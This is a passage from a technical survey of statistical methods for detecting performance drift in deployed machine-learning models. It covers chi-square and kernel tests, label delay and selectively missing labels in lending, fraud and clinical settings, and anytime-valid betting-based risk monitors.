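and add up the ten results. If nothing has changed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one for each error rate that can vary by chance. A test of the full table also checks whether the cells are as common as before. The table has 20 entries, for ten cells and right or wrong predictions, and since they must add up to the total it has 19 degrees of freedom. This is a simple joint-distribution test.

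With more degrees of freedom, chance alone produces larger sums, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. A real shift raises the average of the sum by an amount called the noncentrality, λ. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% in every cell, all three tests have approximately the same value,

λ = n · 0.05² / 0.09 = n/36

but they need different values of λ to reach 80% power. The noncentral chi-square distribution gives these:

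| Test | Degrees of freedom | Alarm threshold | λ needed | Labels needed if error rises in every cell | Labels needed if it rises in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 1 | 3.84 | 7.85 | 283 | 28,300 |
| Error rate in every cell | 10 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 585 | 5,850 |
| Full table | 19 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 740 | 7,400 |

The overall test needs 283 labels here rather than 253 mainly because it is two-sided, so it also detects a fall in the error rate. A joint-distribution test can't avoid this, since it responds to change in any direction. With a two-sided threshold, the earlier formula would give about 316. The chi-square calculation gives a lower figure because it uses the old variance throughout.

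In the running example, the test of the full table needs 37 days of labels to detect a rise that a one-sided count of mistakes can detect in 13. With 100 cells instead of ten, it would need about 2,000 labels, or 100 days. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives a normal approximation to the noncentral chi-square. Under this approximation, when there are many degrees of freedom and the shift is weak, the λ needed for a given power grows with the square root of the degrees of freedom. With only 10 or 19 degrees of freedom, the approximation gives slightly too few labels, about 535 and 690, where the noncentral chi-square gives 585 and 740.

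The last column of the table shows a case where the more general test, which checks every cell, needs fewer labels than the overall test. If the error rate rises to 15% in only one of the ten cells, the overall rate rises by half a percentage point, to 10.5%. The overall test would then need about 28,300 labels, five times as many as the test of every cell. An operator who knew in advance which cell to watch would need 283 labels from that cell, or about 2,830 in total.

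A larger local failure strengthens the case for testing each cell. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 60% in one cell and stays the same elsewhere, the overall rate rises to 15%. The overall test again needs 283 labels, but the test of every cell needs only about 60 (a rough figure, since the chi-square approximation is poor with so few cases per cell). If the error rate rises by five points in half the cells and falls by five points in the rest, the overall test detects the change no more often than it would raise a false alarm without one, while the test of every cell still needs about 585 labels.

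Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, prove how far reference data can compensate when the number of cells is large. For two unknown distributions over k cells, the smaller sample must contain at least about

√k / ε²

cases, up to a constant factor, however large the other sample is. Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the cells' probabilities. The square root is related to the birthday paradox. A small sample spread over many cells reveals little until several cases land in the same cell, which starts to happen after about √k cases.

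To detect a fixed, large difference across a million cells, two samples of equal size would each need on the order of 10,000 cases. With a reference sample of a million cases, the recent sample would need only on the order of 1,000, but increasing the reference sample to a billion would not reduce that number further. Reference data therefore help more here than in the test of a single error rate.

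Testing whether a shift is small is much harder than testing whether there is any shift. Bhattacharya and Valiant cite a result that distinguishing a difference of at most 0.1 from one of at least 0.9 takes on the order of k/log k cases, even if the reference distribution is uniform and fully known. For a million cells, this is about 70,000 cases rather than 1,000, again ignoring constants. An operator who wants a joint-distribution test to tolerate small, harmless changes could therefore need far more labels than one who wants to detect any change.

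### Local shifts and kernel tests

Kernel tests also lose power when there are fewer labels, even though they don't divide inputs into cells. For a kernel that never exceeds 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Solera and Palazzi's test with a mathematical threshold raises an alarm when the estimated distance (the square root of MMD²) exceeds about √(40/m), where m is the number of labelled pairs in each sample. The distance can't exceed √2, so with fewer than 20 pairs in each sample, the test can't raise an alarm even if the two samples have nothing in common. A permutation threshold is less strict, but it also rises as the number of pairs falls.

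The effect of a local shift follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are two classes, P(X) hasn't changed, and the kernel for labels is 1 if two labels match and 0 otherwise. Let Δ(x) be the change in the probability of a positive label for input x. Then

MMD² = 2 · E[ k(X, X′) · Δ(X) · Δ(X′) ]

where X and X′ are two independent inputs and k is the kernel for inputs. In the lending example, Δ is −1 for salaried applicants and +1 for self-employed ones, and k is 1 when two applicants have the same type of job. Half of all pairs match, so MMD² is 2 × 1/2 = 1, as before.

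The bandwidth of k determines what the test can detect. If it is very wide, k is almost the same for every pair, and MMD² depends only on the change in the overall frequency of positive labels, which is the average of Δ. The test then resembles the test of the overall error rate and would miss the reversal in the lending example, because the positive and negative changes cancel. If the bandwidth is very narrow, only pairs of close neighbours contribute to MMD², and a small sample contains few of them.

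Suppose that the relation between inputs and labels changes for only a tenth of the cases. A pair contributes to MMD² only if both its inputs are in the affected region, which is true of one pair in a hundred. Compared with the same change everywhere, MMD² is 100 times smaller for a wide kernel. For a kernel that divides the inputs into ten cells and counts only pairs within the same cell, it is ten times smaller, because pairs in different cells contribute nothing even when the change is everywhere. These are the same factors as in the table above. With a fixed kernel, the random variation in MMD² is roughly proportional to 1/n when nothing has changed, so detecting an MMD² 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many labels.

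A similar rule applies when a shift affects a random share of cases instead of a region. If a share s of recent cases comes from a new distribution and the rest from the old one, MMD² is exactly s² times what it would be if every case came from the new one, so changing 10% of the cases gives 1% of the signal. Pullu and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in their reproduction of the *Failing Loudly* image experiments. They report that adversarial changes, which alter pixels slightly to mislead a classifier, were the hardest to detect when only a small share of images contained them. The weak shift that their kernel test missed at Trendyol also changed few cases, flipping at most about 1.4% of labels.

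### How irrelevant inputs hide a shift

An image or a long customer record contains many details unrelated to a given shift. Cases differ in these details, and a kernel test has to detect the shift among those differences.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) challenges a common belief that kernel tests work equally well in high dimensions. The belief comes partly from a proof that the error in estimating MMD² does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee power, because the true MMD² can shrink towards zero as d grows. For example, an estimate accurate to within 0.01 can be useless for detecting a difference of 0.001.

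Another source is the choice of simulations. Suppose two samples come from bell-shaped clouds of points whose centres are one unit apart along every coordinate. Each added coordinate provides more evidence, so telling the samples apart becomes easier as d grows. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed. For these clouds, this means the centres differ by one unit along a single coordinate and match along all the others. In their simulations of such cases, the power of the kernel test fell as d grew, at every bandwidth they tried.

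They also calculate how fast the signal shrinks. For two such clouds with the same standard deviation σ, and a kernel of the form exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²),

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / [ γ² · (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1) ]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres. A popular rule sets the bandwidth γ to the median distance between cases, which grows like σ√d. MMD² then falls in proportion to 1/d, from about 0.034 with ten coordinates to about 0.0036 with 100, if the centres are one standard deviation apart. With a bandwidth that stays fixed as coordinates are added, it falls exponentially. The median rule is the best choice in this example but not always. For clouds with heavier tails and a different kernel, Reddi and colleagues found that much wider bandwidths worked better.

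Ramdas and colleagues turned this into a formula for power. Let Ψ be the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and let each sample contain n cases. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the bandwidth is wide enough and the shift is weak, the power at a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + nΨ² / √(8d))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To keep the power constant as d grows, n has to grow in proportion to √d.

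To detect a shift of half a standard deviation with 80% power, a one-sided test along the direction of the shift needs about 50 cases per sample, regardless of how many other coordinates there are. The kernel test needs about 310 with 100 coordinates and about 2,850 with 10,000, according to the fuller version of Ramdas and colleagues' formula, which also covers stronger shifts.

Ramdas and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no test can guarantee more power than the kernel test against a shift whose direction is unknown, so the loss of power isn't caused by the kernel. The kernel test detects differences in means as well as specialised tests that can detect nothing else, so its ability to detect other changes doesn't reduce its power. They also compare faster versions of the kernel test, whose computation grows more slowly with the number of cases, and find that these have less power.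 An operator with a few hundred labels has little reason to use them, since the full calculation takes almost no time on so few cases.

These formulas are probably optimistic for concept shift, because they apply when the means differ. In the lending example, with jobs and outcomes coded as +1 and −1, the average of each column is zero before and after the reversal. Only the average of their product changes, from +1 to −1. Ramdas and colleagues expect such differences in second moments to require more cases to detect than differences in means. In one of Reddi and colleagues' examples, only the variance of a single coordinate changes, and MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/d² instead of 1/d.

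*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a related weakness in a popular test of whether two sets of variables are independent. In high dimensions, the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate if the two sets are related non-linearly and no coordinate of one is correlated with any coordinate of the other. Testing for independence is a different task, but it relies on the same kind of pairwise distances, so a kernel test on raw inputs may have the same difficulty if a concept shift changes only how features combine to determine the label.

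The formula with Δ shows why. When d is large, most of the distance between two cases comes from coordinates unrelated to the shift, so k is nearly the same for every pair. The test can then detect little more than the change in label frequencies. A separate kernel for labels doesn't solve this, because it doesn't identify which inputs matter. An operator can reduce the number of coordinates before testing, but may discard the ones in which the relation has changed.

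### When a few labels are enough

Detecting a large shift takes few labels. By the formula for the error rate, detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 20 labels, which the operator in the running example collects in a day. The binomial distribution gives a power of 76% for this sample. The complete reversal in the lending example is even easier to detect, because the first labelled case after the change would be a salaried applicant who defaulted or a self-employed one who repaid, and the reference data contain neither.

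A shift that also changes P(X) can be detectable without new labels, because the factor p_later(x)/p_ref(x) is no longer 1 and every unlabelled input provides evidence. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1% of patients and, one January, flags 5%. At 1,000 patients a day, the number flagged would rise from about one to about 50, which anyone would notice the same day. Labels would also reveal a change this large quickly. If the true share of patients with pneumonia had risen from 0.1% to 5%, a random sample of 32 labelled patients would have an 81% chance of including at least one case, compared with 3% before.

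Lipton and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from one of two samples. When they removed half, a test on the classifier's one-dimensional output had more power than a kernel test on the raw images. The classifier had already learned to ignore most of the variation between images that weakens the kernel test. Pullu and colleagues point out that kernel tests on inputs also detect missing classes indirectly, through the effect on the mix of images.

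A moderate change in P(Y | X) is therefore hard to detect when the inputs look the same. If the rise from 10% to 15% in the running example were such a change, the unlabelled inputs would not help detect it, and the operator would need those 13 days of labels even if each label arrived immediately.

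## What late and selectively missing labels do to detection

The estimate of 13 days ignored label delay. In the running example, every label takes 60 days to arrive, so for 60 days after the error rate rises, the operator receives only labels for predictions made before the rise, and these look normal. Data stream researchers call this delay verification latency, and Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when a change is detectable despite it.

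### Delay and scarcity add up

If every label takes equally long, the earliest time at which the operator can expect an alarm is roughly

label delay + labels needed / labels per day

Detecting the rise in error rate from 10% to 15% with 80% power takes 253 labels. Labels arrive 60 days late, at 20 a day, so the alarm comes after 60 + 253/20, or about 73 days. By then the model has made about 3,650 extra mistakes, at 50 a day. It makes 3,000 of them before the first label from after the change arrives.

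More labelling shortens only the second part of the sum:

| Labels per day | Label delay | Days until the alarm | Extra mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 days | 73 | 3,650 |
| 100 | 60 days | 63 | 3,150 |
| 1,000 | 60 days | 61 | 3,050 |
| 20 | 30 days | 43 | 2,150 |
| 20 | 7 days | 20 | 1,000 |

Labelling every prediction would take 50 times as much work and save 12 days, whereas halving the delay would save 30. An operator can often shorten a delay caused by a backlog, such as scans waiting for a radiologist, but can't shorten the wait for a two-year loan to end.

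Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, derive a similar sum for rare classes. Suppose a class makes up a share p of all cases, the operator labels a random share b, and every label takes Δ cases to arrive. To keep the probability of having no labelled case of that class below δ, the operator has to look back over at least

Δ + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p·b))

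cases. In the running example b is 2%. For a class that makes up 1% of cases and a δ of 5%, the second part is about 15,000 cases, or 15 days. With the delay, the operator has to look back 75 days to be reasonably sure of finding a single labelled example.

The mistakes also continue after the alarm. Solozobov points out that regulated banks must validate a new model before deploying it. Each week of validation would add 350 extra mistakes.

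A change that lasts less than 60 days is over before its first label arrives. If the error rate rises for 30 days and then returns to 10%, the alarm still comes around day 73, which is 43 days too late for withdrawing the model to help. The operator could use the alarm to find and correct old decisions, but retraining on labels from those 30 days would fit the model to conditions that no longer exist. A five-day change also yields only 100 labels, which give 43% power to detect it however long the operator waits.

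A detector can still find a lasting change when labels are long delayed, but it finds it late. For such changes, *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning from late labels, is therefore too strong in claiming that detectors fail when the delay is long. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, use a more informative measure, the delay divided by the length of the transition from old conditions to new. Labels from the start of the transition arrive when it is a quarter complete if the ratio is 0.25, and long after it has finished if the ratio is 2. Awad and Sengar use the ratio to study how well models predict, so their experiments don't show how it affects detection.

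### Windows that mix old and new cases

The 73-day figure is based on testing only labels from after the change. In practice the operator doesn't know when the change happened and usually tests the most recent labels, some of which predate the change.

Suppose the operator tests the latest 500 labels, which cover 25 days. Five days after the first new labels arrive, only 100 of the 500 come from after the change, so the expected error rate is 11% across the window, compared with 15% among the new labels. By the normal approximation, the test has about 18% power, compared with 43% for a test on the 100 new labels alone. The 500-label test reaches 80% power on about day 78, and a 1,000-label test does so on about day 85.

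A shorter window would react faster to this change but miss smaller ones. A single test on 100 labels has at most 14% power against a rise to 12%, however long the rise lasts. Choosing a window therefore means guessing how large the change will be.

Delays that vary from case to case can also mix old and new cases. Suppose half the labels take 30 days and half take 90, so the average is still 60. From day 30 to day 90 after the change, ten of the 20 labels that arrive each day are for new predictions and ten are for old ones. An operator who groups labels by arrival date sees an error rate of 12.5%, needs about 954 labels to detect the change, and gets an alarm on about day 78. An operator who groups them by prediction date can separate old cases from new ones. From day 30, this operator collects ten labels a day for new predictions and has the required 253 by about day 55, compared with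 day 73 if every label took 60 days. Grouping by prediction date only works this way if the delay is unrelated to whether the model was right.

### Experiments that vary the delay

Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, compared their ensemble with Page–Hinkley, ADWIN, EWMA and DDM, four standard methods for detecting a rise in the error rate. The data were images of handwritten digits in batches of 64. After every 100 batches, images of one more digit from a different collection entered the stream, which made nine sudden changes. Labels arrived two, four or ten batches late.

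| Method | Batches to detection, delay of 2 | Delay of 4 | Delay of 10 | Changes missed, delay of 2 | Delay of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 41.5 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ADWIN | 23.5 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| EWMA | 32.3 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| DDM | 28.5 | 32.0 | 50.3 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

If label delay simply adds to detection time, raising it from two batches to ten should add eight batches. Page–Hinkley, ADWIN and EWMA took about nine batches longer, but DDM took 22 longer. In a second stream, where the new digits entered gradually, the increase ranged from about five batches to 40. These averages are noisy because each includes only the few changes that the method found. The system also retrained the model after every alarm, so a late or false alarm affected later results.

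*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested a detector that raises an alarm when precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, falls more than 5% below its starting level. The simulation lasted 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, or about 33 days in total. With immediate labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With a delay of a week it came several steps later, and with a delay of a month or a year it never came. In a run this short, labels delayed by a year never arrived, and with a delay of a month only those from about the first two steps did. The result illustrates the delay formula, but it isn't evidence that the detector would have missed the decline in a longer run.

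### When the delay depends on the outcome

In the cases so far, right and wrong predictions have taken equally long to confirm. Loans are different because a default can surface at any time, but the lender can't confirm repayment until the borrower has paid everything back.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans, and 100 of the borrowers will default, spread evenly over the year. After six months the lender knows of 50 defaults. If 90 other borrowers have repaid early, it has 140 labels, and 36% of them are defaults, although the true default rate is 10%. The lender's model predicted that all these borrowers would repay, so its error rate also appears to be 36%. Counting every unfinished loan as repaid would instead make the default rate look too low, at 5%.

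If when a label arrives depends only on the outcome, the labelled loans contain too many defaults, but the defaulters among them resemble defaulters in general. The labelled sample therefore has the wrong P(Y) but the right P(X | Y), which is an artificial label shift. A joint-distribution test that compares these loans with complete reference data tends to raise a false alarm even though nothing has changed, and more labels make this more likely.

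Measures that use only one class, such as recall (the share of truly positive cases that the model flags), are safer when one class's labels arrive later. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which positive labels took 60 steps to arrive and negative labels took five. In one run, recall appeared to be 0.859 when it was really 0.711. They attribute the gap to an excess of negative cases, whose labels arrive first, but this can't be the explanation, since recall doesn't include negative cases. Their larger experiment supports this objection. Over 200 runs of another simulated stream, with random delays that averaged 60 and five steps, the average error in recall was only −0.003. The gap in the single run was probably due to chance or to the labels being out of date.

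Precision and the error rate depend on the mix of classes, so outcome-dependent delay can bias both. Even recall can be biased if label timing also depends on X. For example, if the riskiest borrowers default first, early defaulters may be easier for a model to detect than defaulters in general.

#### Waiting for a fixed horizon

The simplest remedy is to count a case only when it reaches a fixed age, even if its outcome is known earlier. The lender above would wait a year before including any loan, and would have complete labels for all 1,000. But this delays every case as long as the slowest one. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly use windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models.

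A shorter horizon gives earlier but incomplete labels. In the running example, suppose half the model's mistakes are discovered within ten days and the rest within 60. With a ten-day horizon, the operator would know of mistakes on 5% of the sampled cases before the change and 7.5% after it. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 539 cases (27 days of sampling) instead of 253. But the wait for each case is ten days instead of 60, so the alarm comes on about day 37 instead of day 73.

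This assumes that mistakes keep surfacing at the same speed. If the error rate stayed at 10% but three-quarters of mistakes now surfaced within ten days instead of half, the operator would also see 7.5%. The operator can't tell from the ten-day data alone whether there are more mistakes or they are surfacing sooner. A recession could make borrowers default sooner, and a payment holiday could delay defaults and hide a real increase.

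#### Modelling the delay

The lender can also estimate how many defaults are still to come. If half of all defaults normally surface within six months, 50 known defaults imply about 100 in total. After one month, the lender would expect to know of only about eight of those 100, and three more or fewer by chance would change the estimated total by 36. This method gives estimates sooner than waiting does, but they are noisy for recent loans and rely on the same assumption that the timing hasn't changed.

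Prati and de Faria instead fill in each missing label with the model's predicted probability, adjusted to match the labels that have arrived. When the delay depended on the outcome, this made the recall estimate less accurate, changing its average error over the 200 runs from −0.003 to +0.055. The error grew because the adjustment relied on the labels that had arrived early, which were biased.

Filling in missing labels with the model's raw probabilities can also inflate estimated accuracy when the model is overconfident. On a stream of airline flights with realistic label delays, it raised the estimate by about nine percentage points, almost exactly the amount by which the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy. Adjusting the probabilities first reduced the difference between the estimates with and without filled-in labels to less than two points.

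Adjustments based on old labels cannot reveal a pure concept shift sooner, because the values they fill in for missing labels reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes until labels from after the change arrive.

### Labels missing because of the model's own decisions

If the applicants whom a lender refuses become more reliable, its model starts to turn away good customers, and no label ever reveals it.

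Selection can also hide a change among the approved applicants. Suppose a lender approves equal numbers of low-risk and medium-risk applicants, of whom 5% and 20% default, so its overall default rate is 12.5%. It then stops lending to the medium-risk group just as a recession doubles the default rate in both groups. The overall default rate falls to 10%, even though each applicant's risk has doubled. Comparing low-risk borrowers with earlier low-risk borrowers would show the rise from 5% to 10%.

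This comparison works only for the kinds of applicant the lender still approves, and only if approval depends on X alone, in which case selection amounts to an artificial covariate shift.

Fraud detection can have the reverse pattern, with labels missing mainly for the cases the model flags. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 frauds, and the company blocks flagged transactions and investigates only 10% of them. It confirms nine of the 90 frauds the model caught, and customers report all ten the model missed. Recall then appears to be 9/19, or 47%, instead of 90%.

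A monitor can still detect a decline when the bias is steady, because measured recall falls when true recall does. If the model now catches only 80 frauds, measured recall drops to 8/28, or 29%. But if the company doubles its investigation rate to 20% at the same time, measured recall is 16/36, or 44%, which almost hides the decline. The monitor therefore needs a record of how the operator chose which cases to investigate and when that changed.

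Prati and de Faria simulated this kind of selection with a 10% audit of flagged cases. Over 200 runs, recall computed from the available labels was too low by 0.434 on average. Filling in the missing labels with adjusted probabilities reduced the average error to +0.013. Weighting cases by their known audit probabilities also removed most of the original error.

The correction was less reliable on real data with simulated selection. For credit card transactions, it reduced the error in recall from −0.42 to −0.010 when labels were immediate, but only to −0.14 when they were also late. For records of network attacks, it almost eliminated the error in recall but still underestimated precision by about 0.09. An operator who audits no flagged cases has no labels to check the filled-in values against.

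### When a prediction changes the outcome

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the label. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a system that warns of septic shock. A warning leads clinicians to give antibiotics sooner. If the treatment prevents shock, the correct warning looks like a false positive.

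The model predicts what would happen under standard care, so the label the operator needs doesn't exist for patients who receive extra treatment. The operator could monitor only the patients who received standard care, but these are mostly low-risk patients because clinicians tend to treat those at high risk. The model's overall error rate on this group is a poor measure of its performance on all patients. This error rate can also change simply because clinicians start to trust the model more.

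Feng and colleagues propose comparing patients with the same predicted risk instead. For example, the operator can check whether untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% still have the outcome as often as before. This comparison is valid under either of two conditions.

One assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If clinicians also use other information, such as age, the monitor has to record it and compare patients who match on both that information and predicted risk.

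The other condition allows clinicians to use information that the monitor doesn't have, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Let Y(0) be the outcome without extra treatment and q the predicted risk. The condition is that

E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, untreated]

stays the same over time for every q. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain prediction would have the outcome without treatment, but only 20% of those whom clinicians leave untreated do. If these figures later rise to 40% and 30%, the untreated patients give the wrong level but the right increase of ten points. An operator who also retrains the model on new outcomes must keep the retraining cases separate from the monitoring cases, or the comparison can become biased again.

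Selectively missing labels can delay detection when a change mainly affects the patients whose labels are missing. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When the change was greatest among high-risk patients, detection took much longer than with clinicians who ignored the model, because few of the affected patients remained untreated to provide labels. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, clinicians' trust in the model made little difference to detection time.

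Feng and colleagues also broke the condition of constant bias by making clinicians rely more on unrecorded information as soon as the model deteriorated. They designed this to mask the change, and power fell by 30%. They consider such exact timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know when the model began to fail. But clinicians who gradually notice bad predictions could well start to rely on their own judgement, which would weaken the evidence in a similar way.

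They then applied the method to hospital records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, counting patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and an alarm came in late 2020. On the monitoring chart, the change appeared to have begun in May, so detection took about half a year even for an outcome that appears soon after surgery.

The cause of the alarm is uncertain. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, which may have altered who counted as untreated. Feng and colleagues had set the false-alarm rate at 20% and estimated the model's initial performance from only 200 patients. In their simulations, false alarms exceeded the intended rate when this sample was small.

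Randomisation can provide the missing labels if the operator can justify it. Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's recommendation from randomly chosen patients where this is ethical, and a lender can approve some applicants at random. The Spanish lender that approved 1,967 applicants this way had about 530 more delinquent loans than it would have at its ordinary rate. It still had to wait for the borrowers to miss their payments to get the labels.

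## Testing the error rate instead of the whole distribution

An operator with few labels can test whether the model has got worse instead of testing for any change in inputs and labels. This test represents each labelled case by a single number, its loss. In the running example, it reduces the labels needed from about 740 to 253.

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed the standard version of this test, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* calls supervised risk monitoring. The test works with any loss that has fixed upper and lower limits. Financial losses may not qualify, because one enormous loss could change the average, and no sample can rule out such a loss.

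### How the test works

The test tracks the running risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over every case since monitoring began. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance and a false-alarm rate, and divide the false-alarm rate between two bounds. For example, 5% could become 2.5% for each.
2. From the reference data, compute an upper bound U on the reference risk. The true risk exceeds U with a probability of at most 2.5%.
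3. After each new label, compute a lower bound L on the running risk. The probability that L *ever* exceeds the true running risk is at most 2.5%.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most 5%.

Suppose the model in the running example was wrong on 10% of 18,500 reference cases. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of

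√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 18,500)) ≈ 1 percentage point

so U is 11%. With a tolerance of one point, the alarm threshold is 12%.

With only 1,000 reference cases, the margin would be 4.3 points and the threshold 15.3%, so a rise to 15% would almost never trigger an alarm, however many labels the operator collected. Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose here because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the observed variance. In one of their simulations, these bounds gave a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 reference cases.

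### Why an ordinary test cannot be repeated

An ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Testing again after doubling the sample raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 8%. If the operator keeps adding data and testing, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this by simulating a stream of ones and zeros with a true average of 0.6. They computed two lower bounds on the average, an ordinary one based on the normal approximation and an anytime-valid one. Each was supposed to exceed the true average at most 10% of the time, and both met this limit when checked once. But when the researchers rechecked the bounds as data arrived, the ordinary bound had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. The anytime-valid bound stayed within the limit.

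One remedy is to divide the false-alarm rate among all future tests. For example, test number i could get 6/(π²i²) of the total, because these shares add up to one. With a total of 5%, the hundredth test would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003%, and would raise an alarm only for a result at least 4.5 standard deviations above normal, instead of 1.645. This method loses power because it ignores the overlap between tests, each of which includes all the data from the one before. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that their anytime-valid bound was tighter.

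### Testing by betting

That bound comes from an imaginary gambler who bets that the error rate is above some value m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each label multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − m)

where z is the loss and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the label arrives. If m is 10% and λ is 0.556, each mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.944. When the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

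By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The operator can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. To get a lower bound on the risk, the operator runs such bets against many values of m and takes the smallest value for which the wealth hasn't yet reached 20.

If the true error rate is 15%, this bet reaches 20 after about 260 labels on average. It has an 80% chance of doing so within about 370 labels, while a single test of fixed size needs 253 labels for the same power. Being able to check at any time therefore requires about six more days of labelling. But about half the time, the betting test raises an alarm within 190 labels.

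These figures assume that the operator knows the old error rate exactly, allows no tolerance, starts the test on the day of the change and chooses the best bet for a rise to 15%. With the 12% threshold from the earlier example and a 2.5% error rate for the lower bound, the test needs about 940 labels on average even with the best bet, which takes 47 days on top of the 60-day label delay.

The betting bound also assumes that the risk stays constant while the test runs. When the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different anytime-valid bound, which holds for the running average of the risk.

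In a test on images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, moving the digits within the image was the only one of three distortions that consistently triggered an alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest fog consistently triggered one. Both tests had a label for every image. Each distortion was also present from the first image, so the tests don't show how quickly the method responds to a change after a long normal period.

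### How old data delay the alarm

The running risk responds slowly after a long normal period. Suppose the model's error rate is 10% for a year, while the operator collects 7,300 labels, and then rises to 15%. The true running risk takes another 91 days to pass 11% and 243 days to pass 12%. If the rise lasts only a month, the running risk peaks at about 10.4%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this counts as a benign shift, even though the model made 50% more mistakes during that month.

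*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss stays below a fixed limit at every moment, so a month above the limit makes the hypothesis false even if the yearly average is below it. The paper uses the same kind of bet, and its guarantee doesn't require cases to be independent.

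However, old data also slows detection when the bet starts at launch. In the running example, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 1.1% per label while the error rate is 10%. After a year it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, and the gambler has to make up the whole loss before reaching 20. Timans and colleagues therefore give a worst-case detection delay that grows with the time before the change.

They reduce the problem by basing the size of the bet on past losses. When the average past loss is below the limit, the gambler bets nothing and so loses nothing. But if that average covers the whole history, it takes a long time to rise above the limit after a change. Using only recent cases makes the monitor respond faster, although Timans and colleagues warn that if those cases are misleading, they can increase the chance of a false alarm.

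They tried the method on several data streams, including satellite images that a model classified by land use. The model had been trained on the first 11 years of images, and they monitored it over the next five. The betting method detected violations sooner than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the running average directly with the limit was faster but raised false alarms. That comparison left out the margin for chance in Podkopaev and Ramdas's lower bound, so its results aren't evidence against their method.

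Other anytime-valid monitors have similar difficulties. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a bound on detection delay that grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases before the change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor for changes in how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, and states that after a long stable period, evidence of a change may fade before the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can also raise an alarm when the probabilities become more accurate.

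#### Starting a new test at every step

Another solution is to start a new test with each label, so that one test always begins right after the change. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, do this with confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Their method declares a change when no single value lies in all the current intervals. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, instead add up the evidence from the tests. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes such a detector as investing a new dollar at each step.

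Starting many tests creates more chances for a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas therefore guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α, the average run length is at least 1/α labels. An α of 5% would guarantee an average of only 20 labels, or one day in the running example. To guarantee an average of a year, the operator needs an α of 1/7,300, so each bet has to reach a wealth of 7,300 instead of 20.

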